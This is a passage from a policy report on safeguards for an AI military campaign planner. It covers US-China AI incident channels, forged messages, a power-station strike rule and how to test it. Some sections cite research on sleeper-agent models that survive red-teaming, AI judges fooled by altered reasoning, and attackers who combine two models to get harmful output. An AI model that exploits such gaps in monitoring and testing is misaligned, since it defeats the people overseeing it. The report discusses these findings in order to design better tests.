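"Still under investigation" is a useful addition to the four messages. A government that does not yet know whether its own missile went astray can honestly say so within minutes, while a full admission may take days.

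Jiang also proposed protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase for different amounts of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by members of the dialogue including Sisson, divides an AI-powered crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A hotline would be most useful between effect and response, when the victim has seen the damage but not yet acted.

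The two governments adopted part of this agenda within weeks. After a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). It was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

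Chinese and US officers continued military talks in Washington on November 2 and 3, where they discussed crisis communication, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could cover anything from a minister who reads the whole file to an officer who presses a button. Jiang's shared definition would address this ambiguity.

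*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification, so it could not stop a government that wants to escalate, but it might help two governments that want to avoid war and are unsure what just happened.

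Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that calls to Beijing went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defense secretary, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. If a warning about a power station also went unanswered, the silence would not be evidence of guilt or innocence.

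Even if the other side is willing to talk, a call may come too late. The existing line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set one up. That could be quick enough for an exchange of air raids several days apart, but a cyber exchange with a response every hour would probably be over before the call took place.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the older Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They argue that such dialogues last when the two sides meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and see some value in taking part. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would go no further than exchanging technical best practices, and doubt that talks can produce agreed red lines on military escalation. They may be right about red lines,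 but an incident channel requires much less, because a government can explain an accident without giving up any weapon.

A channel used for the first time during a war is likely to fail, so officers should practice using it in peacetime, with a standard form for each of the four messages. Belligerents may cut direct contact, so a neutral government should be ready to carry messages between them.

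### Forged messages

Anyone who can imitate a government can misuse its channel. A third party that wants a wider war might forge an insulting reply to a warning, or an enemy might send a false apology in the name of a militia it controls. AI-generated voices and video make such forgeries easy to produce. A proposal published in China-US Focus would add an arrangement for incidents involving AI-generated content to existing crisis channels, giving the two sides a few hours to deal with such an incident together.

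Codes exchanged before the war, digital signatures and a return call on a second line would catch most forgeries. To limit the harm from the rest, the planner's side can pause for a few hours in response to an unverified message, but should never count it as evidence for a release. A forged apology can then at worst delay a response slightly, and a limit on the number of such pauses prevents an enemy from prolonging the delay with repeated forgeries.

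An adversary can also jam the line. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) work at the Institute for Security and Technology, whose CATALINK project aims to build a crisis communication system that would survive such disruption.

### How much to publish

Deterrence depends on what the enemy expects. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in May that diplomacy can strengthen deterrence by telling a rival how the United States intends to respond to specific behaviour. A government could go further and publish everything about its rule, including the evidence threshold and the sensors it relies on. Allies and neutral countries could then check each finding, and the enemy could not easily dismiss a response as a pretext.

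An enemy can treat a published threshold as an allowance. If the rule ignores any attack that destroys less than 500 megawatt-hours, the enemy can destroy 490 a night, or 14,700 in a month, without a response. If the sensors are published too, the enemy learns what to avoid and a third party what to fake. The enemy can also exploit a published list of spared targets by parking its radars beside them.

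Deliberate ambiguity avoids telling the enemy how much it can do without provoking a response. In a letter of January 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons or destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and threatened "the strongest possible response" without saying what it would be. Iraq used no chemical weapons in the war that followed but set fire to hundreds of oil wells, so the letter is weak evidence for or against ambiguity. In the power-station game, a vague threat deters only an enemy that thinks the chance of a response is above two thirds. Ambiguity also leaves the enemy unable to tell a limited response from an open-ended attack. Only the warning to the enemy can be ambiguous, since the planner's software needs a definite rule, which spies or a leak may reveal.

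The best compromise is to publish the rule and keep the detection method secret. The enemy would know that any deliberate strike on a power station lifts the limit, roughly how large the response will be and what will end it. The evidence threshold, the sensors and the number of small incidents the planner's side tolerates would stay secret.

The secrecy helps most when the detector is poor. If the detector finds 86% of real strikes and every finding draws an answer, the enemy loses an average of 2.58 points per strike and gains 2, so revealing the detection rate would not make an attack worthwhile. If it finds only 60%, the average loss falls to 1.8 points and attacking becomes worthwhile. But a government that hides a poor detector is relying on a bluff, which an enemy can test with a few deniable strikes.

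Secrecy also makes a finding harder for outsiders to trust. Before the war, the government could leave a sealed copy of the full rule with a neutral state, so that it could later prove it had not lowered the threshold after an attack. After each finding, it could show the neutral state some of the evidence.

Experiments could compare these policies. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the researchers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Researchers could use the same design to vary how much players know about a rival's conditional constraint, and measure how often players strike, probe the constraint's limits or mistake a small response for the start of a larger war.

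## Combining the safeguards and testing them against different adversaries

The rule below combines the safeguards into one procedure for the power-station case. It is an untested illustration with example numbers. It lifts restrictions only on targets that the planner's side could lawfully attack anyway, so it can allow a response after a single strike without waiting for a second.

```
LIMIT      The planner may not propose strikes on power stations.
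           The absolute list stays protected in every step below.

1 REPORT   When a power station is damaged, open a case.
           Label the cause "unknown".

In the second step, finding, the detector collects evidence for up to 5 days. The procedure ends with the limit still in place if the probability of a deliberate enemy strike is below 90%, if every source would be easy to fake, or if the strike responds to an error by the planner's own side and does no more harm than the error did.

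3 DRAW     With a 10% chance, forgive: send a protest, log the draw, stop.

Step 4, notice, requires sending the enemy the charge, a summary of the evidence, terms for settling the matter and a way to reply. After 48 hours, the reply, new evidence and any new strikes are added to the assessment. If the probability falls below 90% or the enemy meets the terms, the limit stays in place and the procedure stops.

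5 DECISION The minister reads the file.
           Keep the limit and stop if the minister refuses
           or does not answer within 24 hours.

Step 6, the release, allows up to 4 strikes on listed substations over 72 hours. Total damage is capped at 90% of the damage the enemy did or 12,000 megawatt-hours, whichever is lower. The release also requires telling the enemy the boundary and the end date.

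7 RETURN   Restore the limit when the time or the strikes run out,
           the enemy meets the terms, or new evidence clears it.
           Start no new release within 7 days of the last one.
           Count strikes made in that time towards the next case.
```

The planner gains from a release, so it has no role until step 6, when it starts proposing strikes on the listed substations.

### How small leniencies add up

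Each safeguard adds another chance that a real violation will go unanswered. Suppose the evidence threshold is so high that the detector finds only 60% of real violations, and the government forgives a third of those. The government then answers only 40% of real violations, which is more tolerance than either safeguard was meant to allow. In the power-station game, a strike gains the enemy 2 points and a full answer takes away 3. With a 40% chance of an answer, the enemy loses an average of 1.2 points per strike, for a net gain of 0.8.

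Much milder settings can have the same effect. In the next table, no step weakens the threat by more than 14%.

| Setting | Threat that remains |
|---|---|
| The detector finds 86% of real strikes | 86% |
| The draw forgives 10% of those | 77% |
| The minister refuses 5% of sound requests | 74% |
| The answer does 90% of the original harm | 66% |
| The war has a 10% chance of ending before the answer | 60% |

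In this game, the threat has to stay above two thirds to deter a calculating enemy. At 60%, the enemy expects to lose 1.79 points for a gain of 2. Five teams could each choose a cautious setting and together build a rule that makes attacks worthwhile. One office should therefore control the total reduction in the threat and decide how much of it each safeguard may use.

The best way to recover the loss is to improve the detector. If it found 99.7% of real strikes, as the sequential test that waited longer did with independent reports, the enemy's expected loss would rise to 2.07 with the other settings unchanged.

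A designer who can't keep every safeguard should compare how many errors each one stops with how many sound responses it blocks. A minister who refuses 70% of unfounded requests and 5% of sound ones is very useful. The random draw blocks 10% of both, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It becomes useful once an exchange has begun, because retaliatory strikes are real and deliberate, and even a perfect detector will confirm them. Some forgiveness is still needed at that stage, but a designer who has to limit leniency should cut the draw before the minister's review.

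The 48-hour wait after the notice also helps both sides, giving reviewers time to catch a false report and a fast attacker time to hit more stations. Step 4 adds those strikes to the case, but the cap on damage limits the response to them. If the enemy destroys one station, causing a loss of 8,000 megawatt-hours, the response may inflict a loss of 7,200. If the enemy destroys four, the response stops at 12,000, or 38% of the harm, which is too little to deter. A designer could carry over the unanswered damage, to be used only if the enemy strikes again. Raising the cap would also work, but it would make every false release more destructive.

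Publishing the rule helps an honest enemy keep its missiles away from power stations, but it also helps an enemy probing for weaknesses work out whether an attack would benefit it. Vagueness also has some theoretical support. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found that a defender who cannot attribute attacks reliably can sometimes gain by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. This finding supports hiding capabilities more than hiding which acts the rule forbids.

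### One minister or several

The rule gives the final decision to one minister, which may be a mistake. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, modelled four allied states that share a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. Each is more likely to vote for retaliation after a real attack than after a false alarm. Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes under 14 sets of voting probabilities. Letting one state decide alone did worst on average. Equal votes did best, usually with two votes required to retaliate. The alliance then retaliated after about 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms.

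That 12% false retaliation rate would be disastrous if many of the detected incidents were innocent. If 20 of 1,000 incidents are real strikes, the alliance would retaliate for 18 of them and for about 118 of the other 980. Aambø's measure of the best voting threshold weights a percentage point of false retaliation the same as a point of missed retaliation, and doesn't account for how rare real attacks are.

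Requiring a third vote corrects this. The table uses the paper's most favourable probabilities, with each voter supporting retaliation after 85% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms.

| Who has to agree | Real strikes answered, of 20 | False alarms answered, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 17.0 | 49 |
| Two of four | 19.8 | 14 |
| Three of four | 17.8 | 0.5 |

Requiring three votes out of four beats relying on a single official on both counts. The calculation assumes that the voters make independent mistakes, which Aambø calls highly unlikely in practice. Four ministers' mistakes would be more independent if each wrote down a judgment before the meeting and some had their own sources.

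### An enemy that makes honest mistakes

A missile aimed at a fuel depot hits the power station next door. The detector soon confirms that the enemy fired it, so only the intent is uncertain. If the probability of a deliberate strike is 70%, the case ends at step 2. The planner's side has lost a power station and does nothing, which is the right result but hard to defend in public.

Suppose the flight path looks suspicious and the estimate is 92%. Unless the strike is forgiven in the draw, the enemy receives a notice. With the odds used earlier for apologies, an apology alone lowers the estimate only to 90.2%, and the file still goes to the minister. If the enemy offers to let neutral engineers examine the flight data, the estimate falls to 49% and the limit stays in place. An enemy that cannot risk the inspection can settle by replacing the damaged equipment. Sending the notice delays the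 planner's side by two days and reveals some of what its sensors can detect.

If the minister approves the release anyway, the enemy will probably retaliate. If the enemy answers every strike and the planner's side answers 74% of them, the exchange would last between seven and eight acts on average. The planner's side can end the exchange sooner if it discovers its mistake, because step 2 then treats the enemy's retaliation as an answer to that mistake.

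### An enemy that probes for gains

A prober might start with a drone that damages one transformer during a storm. The detector reaches 60% confidence, and the case ends without an answer. The prober then repeats the attack, perhaps through a militia. The detector can raise its prior as unexplained incidents accumulate, and a pooled finding can trigger a warning, but until then the prober faces no consequences for small strikes.

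Larger strikes leave better evidence, so the prober must now expect a notice and probably a response. It may send a false apology, which uses up 48 hours but doesn't close the case. It may also hit several stations at once to exploit the damage cap, or choose a station that is worth more to it than what it would lose in the response.

A firm response is most useful against the prober. In their model of uncertain attribution, Baliga and colleagues found that a defender who commits to a policy in advance should get tougher with the adversaries it can most easily deter, who aren't necessarily the most aggressive. These are adversaries whose attacks are easy to attribute, or who react strongly to a higher risk of retaliation. Their policy article, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin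 of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. The 90% threshold follows that advice, but a prober will respond by obscuring the origins of its attacks.

### An enemy set on total war

In this case, the enemy bombs one power station every night and doesn't try to hide it. The detector's estimate passes 90% after the first night. The notice takes two days and the minister can take up to one more, so the enemy can hit four stations before the first response is possible. Over a 30-day month, the rule allows at most four releases, which together permit 16 strikes and 48,000 megawatt-hours of damage. The enemy does 240,000 megawatt-hours of damage in the same month, at 8,000 per station.

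Adjusting the rule won't fix this, because the rule works by changing the enemy's calculation and this enemy has already decided. Air defence and attacks on the bombers continue, since the limit never covered them. If the government wants to strike more power stations, it should openly cancel the conditional limit as a change of war policy and keep the absolute list.

If that exit were automatic, for instance after five confirmed strikes in a week, a third party would gain more from triggering it than from triggering any other part of the rule. Leaving the decision to the government means accepting some days of one-sided damage, but the enemy then has no earlier strike on its power stations to use as a pretext.

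### A third party that stages violations

A third party fires a captured enemy missile at the power station. The debris carries the right markings, and all the nearby sensors give matching readings. Step 2 should still stop the case, because none of this evidence would be hard to fake. But the same rule leaves unanswered every real violation that produces only this kind of evidence, so even though the third party hasn't caused a release, it has given the real enemy cover for its own strikes.

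An attacker can also pose as a private individual. After the hacking of the Democratic National Committee in 2016, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 took credit and claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. Baliga and colleagues report that US authorities determined that Russian security agencies had carried out the hack and used the name to hide their involvement. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), attribution will probably become harder if many attackers use similar AI tools or if AI can copy another attacker's style, although AI may also help investigators sort through complex evidence.

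If the fake gets past the detector, the notice is the next defence. The accused enemy can then produce radar tracks or account for its launchers to show that it did not attack, so the third party has a reason to jam the line or stage a second strike during the wait. The minister would then have to resist public anger over two attacks. If the minister gives in, the release limits the damage to 12,000 megawatt-hours. The enemy's retaliation will be real, so the third party needs only one successful fake, unless the planner's side discovers the fraud and admits its mistake.

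### The five safeguards compared

These adversaries call for opposite settings. With a lower threshold, the planner responds to more of the prober's strikes, but it is also easier to provoke with a staged attack. A longer wait gives an honest enemy time to explain itself, but it also lets a determined one keep bombing. The table gives the main trade-off for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Error it increases | Main exploit | Best reply |
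|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence thresholds | Release on a false or staged report | Missed violations, especially deniable ones | Strikes that leave just too little evidence | Better sensors, an updated prior, and a source that is hard to fake |
| Human authorization | Release on a finding that a careful reader would reject | Missed violations when officials are slow or out of contact | Flooding the gate or cutting the link | One request per finding, named deputies, and no release by default |
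| Forgiveness and cooldown | Long chains after one mistake | Unanswered or late-answered violations | Striking during the wait, or whenever a predictable rule forgives | A random draw below the safe limit, with every strike in the wait counted |
| Limited scope | Heavy damage from a false release | Answers too weak to deter | Attacking several stations at once, or one worth more than the cap | Higher caps fixed in advance for the most valuable stations |
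| Explicit signalling | Answers to accidents, and misread responses | Attacks planned to stay just inside the rule | False apologies and forged messages | Publish the rule, hide the detection method, and verify every message |

### What a test has to prove

Running the rule many times is not enough to test it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices, mostly from US, UK and NATO documents. It divides an assurance case into claims about what the system will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in service. It finds that the argument is the weak part for AI agents. An agent chooses some of its own sources, keeps memories between sessions and may gain new tools after testing, so the system in the field differs somewhat from the one that passed.

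One of their scenarios resembles the problem of a violation log. A system maintains a picture of a naval operation across several watches, and it passes its guesses to the next officer without distinguishing them from observations. A campaign planner could similarly turn "possibly an enemy drone" on Monday into an established attack by Friday. Its software version would not have changed, so nobody would have a formal reason to retest it.

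Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about such systems lack support but narrow ones may be possible. "The planner will not escalate" is too broad. A narrower claim is that no plan containing a listed power station reaches the commander without a valid approval, which a small program outside the planner can enforce. Suppose that program checks five yes-or-no conditions (the approval is valid, the target is listed, the time is right, the damage is under the cap, and the target is not on the absolute list) and how many strikes remain, from zero to four. Engineers can test all 160 combinations to confirm that the program accepts only the four in which every condition holds and at least one strike remains. They must still show that the facts fed into the checks are correct, which is much harder.

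### Planted violations and hostile teams

To measure the detector's error rates, testers can plant incidents whose true cause they know. Some should be real strikes disguised as accidents, and others stray missiles, innocent fires or staged attacks. The main difficulty is that confirming a low rate of false releases takes many tests. If *n* innocent incidents produce no false release, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one innocent incident in 1,000 leads to a release therefore takes about 3,000 incidents with no false release. Missed violations are easier to measure because they are more common. If the detector finds 258 of 300 planted strikes, its estimated detection rate is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82 to 90%.

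Testers can run software through thousands of cases overnight, but they can test a minister on far fewer. Thirty exercises without a wrongful approval would show only that the minister's error rate is probably below about 10%. The exercises are still worthwhile, and CSET's *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage”*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. Testers should also record how often officials reject a request and why, because, as Richard and colleagues point out, when people approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision.

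Past false alarms make good test cases. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, one after another. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, departed from procedure and declared a false alarm, and that investigators found the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. A sound rule should reach the same conclusion without requiring an officer to break procedure. A detector that counted the five detections as five independent reports would fail this test.

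Testers also need to attack the assembled system, because safe parts can form an unsafe whole. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got harmful output from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but succeeded 43% of the time by using them together. For the power-station rule, one hostile team could play the prober and score points for unanswered damage, while another plays the third party and scores points for false releases. Both teams should first attack knowing only the published part of the rule, then try again with the secret threshold, as if it had been stolen. Testers can also insert one false report at different points and see whether agents give it more weight as they pass it on.

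A language model should not be the only grader of the results. In research that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the false-positive rates of AI judges by up to 90%. For this rule, the grader should check whether the limit lifted and what the planner proposed, and give less weight to the planner's explanation.

Designers can then test the whole sequence against simulated opponents in thousands of invented wars, including mixtures of the four adversaries. The useful measurements are false releases, missed violations, the length of each chain and the damage done before the limit returns. Designers should also vary the enemy's gain from a strike, because a rule that works only when the gain is exactly 2 points is too fragile to use.

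Test results also go out of date. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system, feeding it a sample of the real inputs and comparing its behaviour with that of the system in service. If the two begin to differ on violations, the limit should stay in force until someone finds out why. Planted cases need a similar precaution, because if the planner stores them as real attacks, the test has created a false report.

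### What simulation cannot show

The designers of a simulation choose the 2 points an enemy gains from a strike. No test can show what a real government would gain, or whether it would believe the notice. Simulated ministers also don't risk losing an election, as real ones might. The designers have to guess the mix of honest enemies, probers and impostors too, and the real mix can change once adversaries have studied the rule in operation.

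Some failures in the model may not appear in any test. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe sleeper agents, models that have been tampered with to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including red-teaming. Fujimoto and Benz write that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions. They contrast this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. A government has no comparable way to show an enemy that its planner is constrained.

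In their research on testing, Richard and colleagues reasoned from the properties of AI agents and published descriptions of test methods, and ran no tests on a command system. Many of the remedies they discuss come from recent preprints, and classified programs may already do better. Their warning that test results can fail to predict behavior in service is persuasive, but they don't measure how often this happens.

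### Who would do the testing

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for an AI evaluation system that could simulate operational stress and failing networks, check whether enemy AI can hijack or confuse friendly models, and give decision-makers results they can act on (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). Congress has provided for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. In the meantime, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more funding for tests, including trials on simulated "military ranges" under time pressure and in situations prone to escalation.

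The independent testers have meanwhile lost staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the US government's audit agency, GAO, found that large cuts in 2025 had reduced the capacity of the Pentagon's operational test office to oversee the 173 weapon programs on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach the forces with undocumented faults. By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one fast-track route to the field, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That month, the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*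 (2026).

These figures cover weapons and AI oversight in general, and a different office may review a campaign planner. They still make it doubtful that independent testers would have time to plant 3,000 incidents, repeat the work for each new model and argue with a commander about the results. A military that adopts a conditional constraint should decide which office will do this work before it fields the planner, and give that office the power to keep the limit locked until the tests are complete.
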